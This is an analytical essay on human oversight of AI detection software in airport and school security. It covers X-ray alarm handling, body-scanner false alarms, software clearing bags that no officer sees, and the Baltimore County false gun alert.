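Officers found about 8 percentage points fewer knives when some or all of the wrong alarms lay on bags with a weapon in them. Detection fell less for guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, and did not fall for bombs, with officers finding 90 to 93 percent in every group. The officers recognised most of the wrong frames, and those whose wrong alarms were all misplaced were the least likely to accept one, so officers did not simply believe the frames. The researchers suggest that some officers stop searching once they have dealt with the frame. That would fit other research on visual search, but it remains a guess because the researchers did not track the officers' eyes. The frames may do more harm in practice, since at least half of the alarms in this experiment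 were correct and officers could learn its pattern within an hour.

Under automatic referral, even a misplaced alarm can help, because a second officer opens the bag and may find the knife. But an officer who only swabs the framed object would resolve the alarm and leave the knife in the bag. For this reason, Huegli and colleagues want officers to refer every bag with an explosives alarm but still search its image for other threats. Their experiment shows a weakness of on-screen resolution. It did not include automatic referral, so it did not measure how much referral would help. The same is true of the experiments from 2020 and 2022; only Hättenschwiler's team compared the two procedures directly.

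### How well the findings carry over to airports

All of these results come from simulations in which threats were far more common than at any airport; in the 2025 experiment, 24 percent of images contained one. When threats are rare, people miss a larger share of them, and a smaller share of alarms is true. Both effects should make officers at work dismiss more true alarms than officers in an experiment. But an officer at a checkpoint knows that a mistake could kill people, and may take more care than someone clicking through test images. We can't tell from these experiments whether that extra care would outweigh the effects of rarity.

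The equipment has also improved. The 2018 experiments simulated scanners that X-ray a bag from a single angle, and later experiments used two views. CT scanners may have false alarm rates below 5 percent, which could weaken the cry-wolf effect. Fewer false alarms would also mean fewer unnecessary searches under automatic referral, so better scanners do not clearly favour either procedure.

All four studies share an author, Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA. The centre is involved in computer-based training for officers, and it supplied the images and the simulator for the 2025 experiment. That experiment's authors declared no conflict of interest. An organisation that trains officers has little to gain from recommending that a decision be taken away from them, so I would not assume a bias towards referral. Confirmation from an unrelated group would still be valuable.

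*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers something close to it. The Beijing team took 33,819 bag images from checkpoints at a hub airport, along with the decisions that more than 100 officers had made about them. The team ran detection software over the same images and asked a screening expert to judge who had been right. The software correctly flagged 8,288 bags, and officers had cleared 840 of these, about one in ten. If the airport had searched every flagged bag, it would have caught those 840 items. It would also have searched 4,473 harmless bags that officers had rightly let through, or a little over five needless searches for each extra item.

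These were mostly power banks, and about a quarter of all bags contained something banned, so the trade-off would be far worse for bombs. The officers also never saw the software's alarms. A frame on the screen might have helped them notice some of the 840 items, so the records may overstate how many they would have dismissed. The paper errs in the other direction when it estimates how well officers would do if they reviewed only the flagged bags, because it counts all 840 items as caught even though the officers had cleared them. Under that arrangement, the officers' actual decisions would have caught 86 percent of the banned items, not the 96 percent the paper estimates.

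The newest experiment seems to support letting people overrule the machine. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 graduate students examine subway baggage images with software that labelled each one "Danger" or "Safe". The students and software together had a higher sensitivity (d′) than the software alone, by about 70 percent when the software was right 70 percent of the time but only 11 percent when it was right 90 percent of the time. With more finely graded warnings, students using the most reliable software did worse than the software alone.

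With only six students at each level of reliability, the exact figures mean little. Also, d′ rises when people remove false alarms as well as when they find more threats. If a machine has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, and reviewing officers bring these down to 0.74 and 0.005, d′ rises from about 2.5 to 3.2, but six more bombs in every hundred get through. Zhou's result is therefore compatible with the Swiss ones, and a manager who looked only at d′ could choose the procedure that misses more bombs.

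In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified officers followed a machine's alarms for guns and knives more often than students did, although the alarms improved only the students' performance. Half of the bags in that experiment contained a weapon, so an alarm was much more likely to be true than at an airport. Better procedures may also help. In *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) evaluated a fixed protocol for resolving alarms on checked bags and concluded that the protocol could further improve detection with three-dimensional images.

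### What each procedure gains and costs

A simple formula shows how much depends on the officers' willingness to accept true alarms. Let h be the machine's hit rate, m the share of the bombs it misses that officers find for themselves, and c the share of its true alarms that officers accept. (In the inequality about the value of review, c stood for the cost of looking.) Then

joint detection = hc + (1 − h)m.

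Suppose the machine detects 80 percent of bombs and officers find half of the rest. Joint detection is then 0.80c + 0.10, where c is the share of the machine's correct alarms that officers accept. Automatic referral makes c equal to 1. To compare the drawbacks of the two policies, suppose also that officers who may dismiss alarms accept one false alarm in ten, close to the rate in the 2022 experiment.

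| Procedure | Joint detection | Needless searches per 10,000 harmless bags, false alarm rate 5% | The same, false alarm rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen resolution, c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 50 | 200 |
| On-screen resolution, c = 0.95 | 0.86 | 50 | 200 |
| Automatic referral | 0.90 | 500 | 2,000 |

The table counts only searches that follow an alarm. Officers also send some bags that raised no alarm to be searched, but they do so under both procedures. The middle row probably makes on-screen resolution look better than it is, because officers who accept nearly every true alarm are likely to accept more false ones too.

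In this example, officers have to accept at least seven in eight true alarms to do as well with the machine as it does alone. Whether they do so seems to depend on what they are looking at. In the 2020 experiment they accepted about half of the true alarms for the harder explosive targets, and in the 2022 experiment they accepted 58 percent for clear images and 46 percent for cluttered ones. The share must have been much higher in the 2025 experiment, where the software detected 75 percent of the bombs and the officers ended up with at least 90 percent. Even if they had found every bomb the software missed, they would have had to accept about 87 percent of its true alarms to reach that figure. The operator in the San Francisco trial of checked bags accepted a similar share, losing about one hit in eight.

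The 2022 measurements show roughly how much automatic referral could improve detection in a bad case. When there was no alarm, officers found 40 percent of the bombs in clear images and 18 percent in cluttered ones. By the formula, on-screen resolution gives a joint detection of about 0.54 for clear images and 0.39 for cluttered ones. Automatic referral would have raised these to about 0.85 and 0.80, if officers had kept searching the images without alarms as they did before.

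The cost of automatic referral is easiest to judge per extra bomb found. This example again uses the deliberately high figure of one bomb in a million bags, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, three minutes per search and staff costs of $40 an hour. If officers would otherwise accept only half of the true alarms, automatic referral finds one extra bomb for every 112,500 extra searches, at a cost of about $225,000 in wages. If they would accept 95 percent, finding one extra bomb takes more than a million extra searches and costs about $2.25 million. With one bomb in a billion bags, the searches and costs are a thousand times higher in both cases. These costs leave out passengers' time. Searches can also fail, so some bombs that reach secondary screening would still get through under either procedure.

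An airport that can't carry out that many searches can instead raise the alarm threshold and refer every remaining alarm. Suppose again that officers find half of what the machine misses. In the 2020 experiment, one machine detected 60 percent of explosives with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. With automatic referral, it would give a joint detection of 0.80. Another machine detected 86 percent with a false alarm rate of 20 percent. With on-screen resolution, it would match that figure only if officers accepted about 85 percent of its true alarms. A less sensitive machine can therefore be safer if officers must refer all its alarms than a more sensitive one whose alarms they may dismiss, though it may also mean more searches.

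For explosives, then, the evidence favours automatic referral wherever the false alarm rate is low enough for staff to search every alarmed bag properly. Reviewing officers dismiss false alarms very efficiently, but they also dismiss true alarms, most often when the explosive is hard to recognise. At a checkpoint where a fifth of bags raise an alarm, on-screen resolution may still be the better choice, because hurried searches miss things too.

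Alarms for guns and knives could reasonably follow a different rule. An officer can often see that an object marked as a possible pistol is a hairdryer, but nobody can tell by eye what a dense block of organic material is made of. Huegli and colleagues would send weapon alarms to secondary screening as well, once the software is accurate enough. No experiment described here compared the two procedures for weapon alarms, so the case for taking that decision away from officers is weaker.

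### Alarms on the body

An officer cannot resolve a body scanner alarm on the screen, because the scanner marks a place on a generic outline without showing what is there. This protects the passenger's privacy, but it means the officer can settle the alarm only by checking the passenger. TSA's advice page for travellers, *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*, explains that additional screening may follow, including a pat-down. Body scanners therefore work by automatic referral, whether or not an airport favours it for bags.

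Body scanners seem to raise more false alarms on some passengers than on others. In *Aviation Security* (2022), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recorded complaints from civil rights organisations that the scanners regularly alarm on coarse hair, religious headwear and prostheses. TSA officials at all four airports that GAO visited agreed that screening practices could lead to more referrals for some passengers, including transgender people, people with disabilities and people who wear religious headwear. Techdirt's *GAO Tells TSA It Needs To Make Sure Its Screening Tech Still* reported that officers in GAO's discussion groups described frequent alarms on much the same passengers. Earlier, Business Insider had summarised a news investigation that found more false alarms for afros, braids and dreadlocks, and an older GAO report that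 found more for obese passengers.

The pattern is credible because the TSA's own staff and its critics give such similar accounts. But GAO warns that its interviews can't be generalized to the whole country, and at the time the TSA had collected no data on who was referred, so we don't know how widespread the pattern is.

A human decision helped cause false alarms for transgender passengers. National Law Review explained that the older software had one setting for men and another for women, and that the officer chose between them by looking at the passenger. If the setting did not match the passenger's body, the scanner could treat part of that body as a hidden object. An officer took part in every one of these scans, but at a step that could contribute to the error and not correct it.

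In March 2022 the TSA announced that it would replace this software, using $18.6 million from Congress. TSA (2022) said that until the new version was ready, officers would use less invasive checks for certain passengers whose alarm was in a sensitive area. By June 2023 the agency had installed the new software, which needs no male or female setting, at about 340 airports. According to GAO, half as many passengers received a pat-down as in the year before at about 20 airports where the agency collected data, and the reduction lasted through the 2024 fiscal year. Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective* reported a TSA official's statement to a House subcommittee that the software also detects threats better. If so, the agency did not reduce pat-downs by raising the threshold and letting more threats through. The TSA planned further updates for 2026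 that had further reduced alarms in tests.

A lower average alarm rate doesn't show that the burden has become more even. If 50 of 1,000 passengers wear a head covering, and the scanner alarms on 40 percent of them and 8 percent of everyone else, it raises 96 alarms. If an update then cuts the rate for everyone else to 3 percent, the total falls by half, to about 48, but the passengers with head coverings still set off the alarm as often as before. In early 2026 GAO still listed as open its recommendation that the TSA assess whether its screening practices comply with its own policies against discrimination. The TSA had compared how long additional screening took and found that passengers with disabilities in its sample got through it faster than others, but that comparison doesn't show how often they had to undergo it.

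Since February 2025 the TSA has matched pat-down officers to passengers by what it calls biological sex, and it no longer lets transgender officers do pat-downs, according to an Associated Press report published by WSB-TV. Under that wording, a transgender woman whom the scanner wrongly flags could face a pat-down by a man. A transgender officer is challenging the ban in court. *Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint ECF 22* (2026) argues that the ban keeps her from core parts of her job and from promotion.

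Referring a passenger for a body search is more serious than referring a bag, because the search itself is the harm. Clearing a false alarm on a bag takes a few minutes. A pat-down can also show that an alarm was false, but by then an officer has already run their hands over the passenger's body. Passengers can hardly refuse, since airlines must generally turn away anyone who does not consent to a search. The errors also tend to repeat, because a traveller can take a laptop out of a bag before the next flight but cannot leave behind a prosthesis or their hair. Someone on whom the scanner alarms half the time can expect ten needless checks in twenty flights, while a passenger with a 5 percent chance can expect one.

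Letting officers dismiss body-scanner alarms would not solve this. They have no image to judge by, so they would have to rely on the passenger's appearance and manner, and might well clear the people they find familiar and search the rest. It makes more sense to require officers to check every alarm but let them choose how, starting with the least intrusive method that can settle it. The TSA's interim procedure of 2022 worked roughly this way. Officers still had to resolve the alarm, but for some passengers they could do so with less than a full pat-down.

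## When the machine clears a bag that no officer sees

When detection software misses a threat, the bag raises no alarm. Officers who view every image may still find the threat. Under alarm-only viewing, officers see only the images that raise an alarm, so the software alone clears the bag.

### Checked bags

Airports have handled checked bags this way for decades. In a typical US system, the software's check is level 1, on-screen alarm resolution is level 2 and the inspection room is level 3. TSA describes several scanners connected to one control room, with conveyors that sort and track the bags automatically.

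Machines clear bags that no officer sees because there are so many bags to screen. In July 2026 Maastricht Aachen Airport in the Netherlands began using a Smiths Detection scanner that can process more than 1,800 bags an hour, or one every two seconds. Passenger Terminal Today's *Maastricht Aachen Airport becomes first in the world to* describes it as the first AI-driven system for checked bags in operational use. Three officers spending six seconds on each image would barely keep up.

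The share of bags that software clears at level 1 is almost exactly one minus the false alarm rate, because nearly all bags are harmless. If the false alarm rate is 20 percent, the software clears about 80 percent of bags. Actual clearance rates are harder to find. TSA officials in Scottsbluff expected officers to open about 5 percent of checked bags, so the software there would have cleared at most 95 percent by itself, and fewer if officers dismissed some alarms at the screen.

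Checked bags are easier to clear automatically than cabin bags in one respect. Passengers can't reach a knife in the hold during the flight, so the software mainly has to find explosives. For cabin bags, it also has to find knives and guns. Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024) reported that checkpoint scanners at the time put a red box around explosives but left officers to find guns and knives themselves. If such a scanner had cleared bags by itself, it would have let through any gun in a bag that didn't set off an explosives alarm.

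### How software recognises a weapon

Explosives detection depends mostly on identifying materials, which is little help in finding a knife, because a knife may be made of the same steel as a spoon. An APIDS relies heavily on shape, which works well for guns and knives because each is usually a single object with a recognisable outline.

The central part of an APIDS is an object detector, a program that draws boxes around parts of an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score, such as "knife, 0.83". The system raises an alarm on the bag if even one box scores above its threshold, which may differ between kinds of object. Under alarm-only viewing, the system clears the bag if no box scores above its threshold and the explosives detection system raises no alarm either.

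Detectors learn from images in which people have already drawn and labelled boxes around objects. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (Takele, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a collection, built from harmless imitations of bombs, with 12,224 images for training and 5,136 for testing. The team kept all images of the same imitation device in one set, because a detector tested on an object it has trained on may do well simply by recognising that object. Before relying on a manufacturer's hit rate, a buyer should ask whether the objects used in its tests were also kept out of training.

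Real images of threats are scarce, so developers also make artificial ones. According to the working paper that the United States presented at the ICAO meeting, the TSA is piloting a system that trains detectors on synthetic images of bags containing test objects. The agency is also developing tests of whether a detector responds to the threat itself or to an irrelevant detail. For instance, a detector could learn to recognise the kind of suitcase that developers repeatedly used for their test guns.

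Each additional kind of object that software looks for adds false alarms. *Artificial intelligence*, a Uniting Aviation article by Bruno Faviero, a co-founder of the detection software company Synapse Technology, gives a false alarm rate as low as 0.2 percent for sharp objects. If software looked for 20 kinds of object at that rate, and the false alarms were independent, it would flag about 4 percent of harmless bags. Adding an explosives detection system with a 5 percent false alarm rate would bring the total to nearly 9 percent. A manufacturer that wants officers to view very few images therefore has an incentive to keep the list of objects short or the alarm thresholds high.

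### Who must view which images in Europe

European law used to depend on officers viewing the images, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), an amendment that took effect in April 2023, allows an alternative. For ordinary X-ray equipment, the rule is still that "each image shall be viewed by the screener". But where an airport uses an explosives detection system, each image "shall be viewed by the screener or analysed by" APIDS software. The word "or" makes alarm-only viewing of cabin bags possible. An airport may use the software as a screening method only in combination with an explosives detection system, so weapon detection alone cannot clear a bag.

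Under the regulation, an officer must resolve an APIDS alarm to their own satisfaction, which can include dismissing it at the screen, but an explosives alarm requires a second screening of the bag by another method. If an explosives detection system was installed before July 2023, officers may still resolve its alarms at the screen when they can identify the object, but only if the equipment is used without APIDS software. An airport that wants software to clear bags on an older scanner must therefore also stop letting officers dismiss explosives alarms at the screen.

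This fits the evidence on explosives alarms fairly well. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) made further changes to the rules on matters such as cargo and airport supplies, but did not change the sentence about viewing cabin-bag images.

Software also needs approval. The 2023 regulation provides for three APIDS standards and generally allows airports to install only products that have an "EU Stamp" or are awaiting one. Laboratories in member states test products under a common process run by ECAC. The detailed requirements are in a separate decision that the Commission doesn't publish, so outsiders can't look up the hit rate a Standard 1 product must reach or the full list of objects it must find. Secrecy makes sense here, but passengers have to trust that the standard is adequate.

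### Where airports use the software

The Netherlands approved Smiths Detection's software in October 2024 (Bielby, 2024), and SeeTrue received Dutch certification the following April. In January 2026, SeeTrue announced that it was the first company with ECAC certification for an APIDS (SeeTrue, 2026). Smiths Detection received the same certification that April and presented it as clearing the way for alarm-only screening. But the certificate shows only that the software met Standard 1 on a particular scanner, not how an airport will use it.

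Frankfurt Airport began regular use of AI detection software in January 2026. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* reports that the software runs on more than 50 CT scanners in all terminals, after months of tests with the German Federal Police. Staff make the final decisions about the items it detects, but that leaves open whether officers also look at images in which it detects nothing. Frankfurt is therefore a clear example of automated detection at scale, but it may not be an example of automated clearance.

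SeeTrue says some airports now use its certified software with alarm-only viewing, so no officer sees the cabin bags it clears. It says these airports have seen immediate gains in throughput, but it doesn't name them or give figures. The claim is plausible because the law permits the arrangement and certified products exist, but a manufacturer's press release is weak evidence of how a checkpoint operates. In Canada, CATSA has been collecting data at Toronto Pearson since December 2025 to measure detection and false alarms by software on a scanner that X-rays each bag from several angles. Its alarm-only tests, which use CT images, were still confined to its own test facility in June 2026.

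The United States has been moving towards alarm-only viewing more slowly than its officials expected. Steve Karoly, a former TSA official, said in *Emerging technologies present benefits and risks for airport security* (Bielby, 2023) that the agency would probably pilot it in 2024 and hoped to deploy it nationwide. David Pekoske, who then led the TSA, said in 2024 that officers would not view "quite so many images". Another official, Melissa Conley, said in AFCEA's *Marrying Algorithms for Travel Safety* that the agency wanted to combine explosives and weapon detection so that officers would not have to look at every bag. Airport Improvement reported that officers still had to review every CT image during the TSA's two-week study of a weapon detector at the Las Vegas airport.

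By July 2026 the TSA had certified SeeTrue's software for one model of CT scanner. SeeTrue (2026) says it installed the software in PreCheck lanes, which serve passengers who have passed a background check, first in Indianapolis and then at airports in several World Cup host cities. The software shows its results on the officer's screen. The announcement doesn't mention alarm-only viewing, so officers in these lanes may well use the software only as advice.

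Equipment is a further obstacle in the US. According to *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026) by A4A, the trade association of the large US airlines, current funding would not bring CT scanners to every checkpoint until fiscal year 2049, but the TSA could finish by 2029 with enough money. Until every checkpoint has one, two passengers with identical bags may be treated quite differently depending on the airport.

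### What officers gain by seeing less

Advocates expect automated clearing to improve officers' attention, shorten queues and make decisions more consistent. Better attention is the most interesting of these benefits because it would address people's documented tendency to miss more threats when threats are rare.

Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a gun, and the software has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. An officer who views every image sees a gun in one of every 100,000. An officer who views only the images that trigger an alarm sees a gun in about one of every 5,600. That is 18 times as often, but still far less often than in the experiments in which people missed many targets. Bombs would remain so rare that the increase would hardly matter. Airports would still need threat image projection to give officers regular practice.

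The extra time may matter more. A hundred images at six seconds each take ten minutes. If only five of them raise an alarm, an officer can spend a full minute on each and finish in half the time. Faviero also cites research in which officers' performance began to decline after ten minutes at the screen, whereas software analyses an image in under 0.2 seconds and doesn't tire. But if the airport uses the saved time to close screens and move officers elsewhere, those who remain may be as hurried as before.

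Software is also more consistent than officers. The same program produces the same output for the same image at the start and end of a long shift, and a passenger's screening would no longer depend on which officer was at the screen.

### Misses that leave no trace

The drawback of consistency is that if the software overlooks a particular object, every lane running the same version is likely to let it through, every day, until someone discovers the fault. If a fifth of officers would overlook that object, the rest would still stop it. An average hit rate of 0.80 can describe either situation, but the software's misses are more worrying at an airport with 50 scanners running one program, because they are not spread among officers with different habits.

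Software also has a fixed list of things to look for. The collections of X-ray images that researchers use to train detectors typically cover far fewer kinds of object than the rules prohibit. The twelve that Takele and colleagues compare have between 3 and 21 categories. Commercial products may cover more, but a detector trained to find knives, guns and scissors has no category for an improvised weapon that resembles none of them. An officer who has never seen such an object can still think it odd and ask a colleague to open the bag.

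Full viewing also provides a running check on the software. When officers keep finding knives that the software hasn't marked, the airport learns that something is wrong. With alarm-only viewing, a fault that makes the software miss more threats shows up only as fewer alarms, which can look like an improvement. Suppose a fault reduces the software's hit rate from 0.80 to 0.60, and officers who view every bag find half of what the software misses. Overall detection falls from 0.90 to 0.80 with full viewing, but from 0.80 to 0.60 with alarm-only viewing.

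Such faults are a realistic concern. GAO told a congressional subcommittee that the TSA had had difficulty ensuring that its screening technologies consistently meet detection requirements. Officers who rarely see an ordinary bag may also lose the practice they would need if they had to take over.

### How good the software would have to be

When officers view only the bags that trigger an alarm, the formula for joint detection loses the term (1 − h)m, the share of threats that officers find after the software misses them. If every alarm leads to a successful search, the detection rate is h, the software's hit rate.

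If the software has a hit rate of 0.80 and officers find half of the threats it misses, full viewing misses 10 threats in 100. Alarm-only viewing with the same software misses 20. To match full viewing, the software alone would need a hit rate of 0.90, which means halving its misses.

A manufacturer can reach that figure with better software, but an airport can also reach it by lowering the threshold. The table assumes that the software starts with a false alarm rate of 5 percent and that the scores of threats and harmless bags follow normal curves of equal width.

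| Share of the software's misses that officers would find | Threats missed per 100 with full viewing | Hit rate needed without it | False alarm rate at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 16.4 | 0.836 | 6.6% |
| 40% | 12 | 0.88 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.90 | 11.4% |
| 75% | 5 | 0.95 | 20% |

The first two rows use the 2022 experiment's results for bombs that caused no alarm, in cluttered and in clear images. The better officers are at finding what the software misses, the more detections are lost when no officer sees the bag.

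On these assumptions, alarm-only viewing looks surprisingly good for weapons. Even in the third row, officers would view only about 11 images in 100 and would catch as many threats as if they viewed them all. Alarms for explosives create more work, because in Europe each one leads to a second screening, and a checkpoint that can search 5 percent of bags by hand can't easily search 11 percent. Lowering the threshold also doesn't help detect objects that the software has no category for, since they may get no meaningful score.

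For weapons, better attention might make up the difference instead, because officers may dismiss weapon alarms at the screen, and some of the alarms they dismiss are true. If the machine's hit rate is 0.80 and officers would find half of the threats it misses, alarm-only viewing breaks even when the share of true alarms that officers accept rises by 12.5 percentage points, for example from 85 to 97.5 percent. That is a large improvement to expect from fewer images and more time, and an airport should measure it before counting on it. Where every explosives alarm already goes to a second screening, better attention at the screen can't make up any of the difference, because officers don't dismiss any true alarms.

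### Limits on unseen clearance

An airport can get some of the benefits without letting software clear every bag that raises no alarm. One option is to rely on software clearance only for threats the software is certified to detect. But if officers remain responsible for even one important kind of weapon, they still have to view every image to look for it. To leave any bag unviewed under this rule, the airport must either wait until certification covers everything it considers dangerous or accept openly that some banned objects will get through.

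It could also limit clearance by type of bag. Faviero describes a gradual transition in which software first marks objects for officers who view every image, and then takes over the search for certain items. In one country, the software looked for lighters, which were in about 10 percent of bags, and saved officers several seconds per image. In the next stage, which Faviero calls "partial autoclear", software clears only bags with low density and no sign of an explosive or a weapon. In the last stage, it clears every bag that raises no alarm, leaving officers less than 5 percent of bags to review. Partial clearance is appealing because software and officers both find simple images easier, so removing the officer from those images should weaken detection less. Nearly empty bags, such as one containing a coat and a book, seem a sensible place to begin.

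As another possible safeguard, officers could also view a random 5 percent of the bags that the software would have cleared. If the false alarm rate is 5 percent, this roughly doubles the number of images they see, to about 10 in every 100 bags. If the software's hit rate is 0.80 and officers find half of the missed threats in the bags they view, random viewing directly catches only one extra threat in every 200.

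Random viewing is useful mainly for what the airport learns from it. Suppose an airport screens 100,000 cabin bags a day, and one in 1,000 contains a banned knife. If the software misses a tenth of these knives, and officers find half of the missed knives in the images they view, the sample will turn up about one every four days. A sudden increase would be a useful warning. If guns are a hundred times rarer, the same sample will turn up a missed gun about once a year, and the airport would learn nothing about bombs from it. Rare threats require deliberate tests, with enough test objects to give a reliable hit rate.

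Officers would also have to search the random images properly, which is difficult if they know that the software found nothing. The airport could mix these images with ones that triggered an alarm, and show the software's frames only after the officer has made a first judgement. It could also project stored images of threats into some of them to test how well officers detect threats. This would test the software too only if the airport inserted the threats before the software analysed the image.

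Finally, an airport could return to full viewing whenever it has reason to doubt the software, for instance after a failed test or an unexplained fall in the number of alarms. Ten lanes that each handle 300 bags an hour produce 3,000 images an hour, and full viewing needs five officers to check them at six seconds an image. Alarm-only viewing would need one officer, assuming a false alarm rate of 5 percent and 20 seconds for each alarm. If the airport has sent the other four home, it would have to close lanes or let the queue grow to return to full viewing, and a manager with a full terminal will be tempted to wait and see whether the fault goes away. The airport should therefore set a rule in advance for when to return to full viewing.

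A software update deserves the same caution even when nothing has gone wrong, because training on new objects can make a detector worse at recognising old ones. Smiths Detection can continue to train the software at Maastricht, and CATSA recently upgraded the detection algorithm on one model of checked-bag scanner across its fleet. For the first weeks after an update, an airport could run the old and new versions side by side and have officers view any bag on which either raises an alarm. This would show where the new version had become worse, with far less work than viewing every bag. It would not reveal threats that both versions miss, so officers would still need to view every bag for some period.

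## When a camera or sensor alert sends staff or police to a person

People at a checkpoint expect their bags to be inspected, but a terminal's cameras and microphones cover everyone there, including people who have only come to collect a relative. An alert about one of them can send a guard or police officer who has never seen the image that triggered it. If the alert is false, an innocent person faces a confrontation, possibly with an officer whose gun is drawn.

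### What the software looks for

The airport in Atlanta, the world's busiest, has about 7,000 cameras. Since June 2026, software has analysed the video from thousands of them in the terminals and at the kerb. *How AI is used in the Atlanta airport's vast surveillance camera network* (Yamanouchi, 2026) describes two main uses. Staff can search the video by description. If a man in a red hat and a blue jacket runs away from an unattended bag, they enter that description and the software finds people who match it, so they no longer have to look for him camera by camera. The software also sends alerts. For example, it notifies the control room when a car has stood at the kerb for too long, and the control room calls someone outside to deal with it.

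The airport's chief information officer told Yamanouchi that the software cannot identify people. That limits the intrusion on privacy, but officers can still stop the wrong person. Several people in a crowded terminal may be wearing a red hat and a blue jacket, and the search may find one of them after the man they are looking for has left the building. The airport's security team says it now responds to some incidents in a quarter of the time it used to take. This is plausible for a search that staff used to do by eye, but it is the airport's own figure.

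Punta Gorda airport in Florida uses software to detect people who follow someone else through a secured door. The Airport Cooperative Research Program's *Enhancing Airport Security* (2024) reports that the software has made the airport better at identifying these incidents and reduced its need for round-the-clock staffing. Sofia Airport in Bulgaria piloted a system that looks for weapons and masked faces, and had people check its output to reduce false alarms. Holden and colleagues list four US airports with gunshot sensors, including Charleston and Los Angeles.

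Staff can conclude more from some of these alerts than from others. If a car has been waiting for ten minutes, the alert is correct, and the driver can move on. An alert about a masked face may be just as accurate, but it is weak evidence of danger, since people cover their faces because of illness or religion. A weapon alert is a guess based on a small patch of an image. The software draws boxes and assigns scores much as an APIDS does with X-ray images, but it works with moving people, changing light and whatever is visible from the camera's position. Even when it correctly detects a gun, the person carrying it may be a police officer.

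### From the camera to the encounter

A weapon alert typically starts when an object in the video scores above the threshold. The software sends a still image or short clip to a control room, where an operator decides whether the object could be a gun. If so, the operator calls the police, a dispatcher passes the message on, and officers go to look for the person. The message tends to get shorter at each step. An operator might see a blurred object near someone's hip, but the officers may hear only that there is a man with a gun.

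If the software notified the police directly, without the operator's check, it would be acting rather than advising. The wording of the message can have much the same effect. "Gun at door 4" and "software has flagged a possible gun at door 4, not confirmed" may describe the same picture, but the first gives officers no reason to doubt that there is a gun. An operator who forwards the software's label without comment has technically made a decision, but has added no information to the alert.

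The operator also has to be able to withdraw the alert. If the operator looks again and sees that the object is an umbrella, the correction must reach everyone who received the alert, including officers already on their way. This is hard because people often pass alerts on by telephone or radio, and the system that sent the alert has no record of whom they told.

France wrote a version of the advice-only position into its law for the 2024 Olympics. According to Lelieur and Yamina (2024), the law allowed software to analyze camera footage for a fixed list of events, including abandoned objects, weapons, and people or vehicles moving against the general flow. Its alerts could only draw attention to an event and could not "in themselves form the basis for any individual decision or prosecution". Such a rule prevents software from dispatching staff or police automatically, but it does much less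 to prevent messages that overstate what the software found or corrections that arrive too late.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

The best-documented example of what can go wrong comes from a school. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student who had been eating a packet of Doritos was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's gun-detection system, which analysed the school's camera feeds, flagged something in his hand.

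Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives most of the times in the table below. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds the review by the company's staff. The Baltimore Banner reports the number of recipients, which comes from an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education.

| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| By 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Reviewed the detection and forwarded it as an alert to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the police department |
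| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a state Safe Schools facilitator with the county police | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The school's principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

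The student told WMAR that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). In November 2026, four students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers. They allege that police held all four at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them.

People had reviewed the alert twice before the principal acted on it, and the second time they reached the right answer within two minutes. According to the inspector general's reconstruction, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone doing this on a phone can easily overlook a cancellation that arrives as another text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

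The district had meant the principal's copy of the alert to be for awareness only. But a picture of a student who may be holding a gun is hard to ignore, and a principal who did nothing would have been blamed if the gun had been real. The underlying fault was that the alert went to people who might act on it at the same time as it went to the people who were supposed to check it. Any of the fifteen recipients who hadn't seen the cancellation could start a police response.

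*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports the students' claim that the district had "no standards or protocols" to protect against false alerts. That seems too strong, since the district had a procedure and its safety staff followed it. But the procedure did not stop a cancelled alert from reaching the police as a current threat. The inspector general found that the schools lose control of an alert once the police have it. He recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in the company's app instead of in text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations. A simpler safeguard would be to have the dispatcher call the safety office before sending anyone. The first officer arrived seventeen minutes after the alert was cancelled.

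The investigation's figures also show how much filtering such a system needs. The company's monitoring service removed 96 percent of what the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same detections, fewer than 4 in 10,000 detections required one. Some of the rest showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were software errors. The students also allege that the software gave the object in the student's hand a 90 percent probability of being a gun. If it did, that number would have badly misled anyone who read it as the chance of a real gun.

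The student is Black, and his family suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and noted that the software detects objects and does not use race. But a detector can still make more errors for some groups without using race as an input, for instance if it handles the contrast between an object and a dark-skinned hand less well. Checking for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups. The student's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software could not show.

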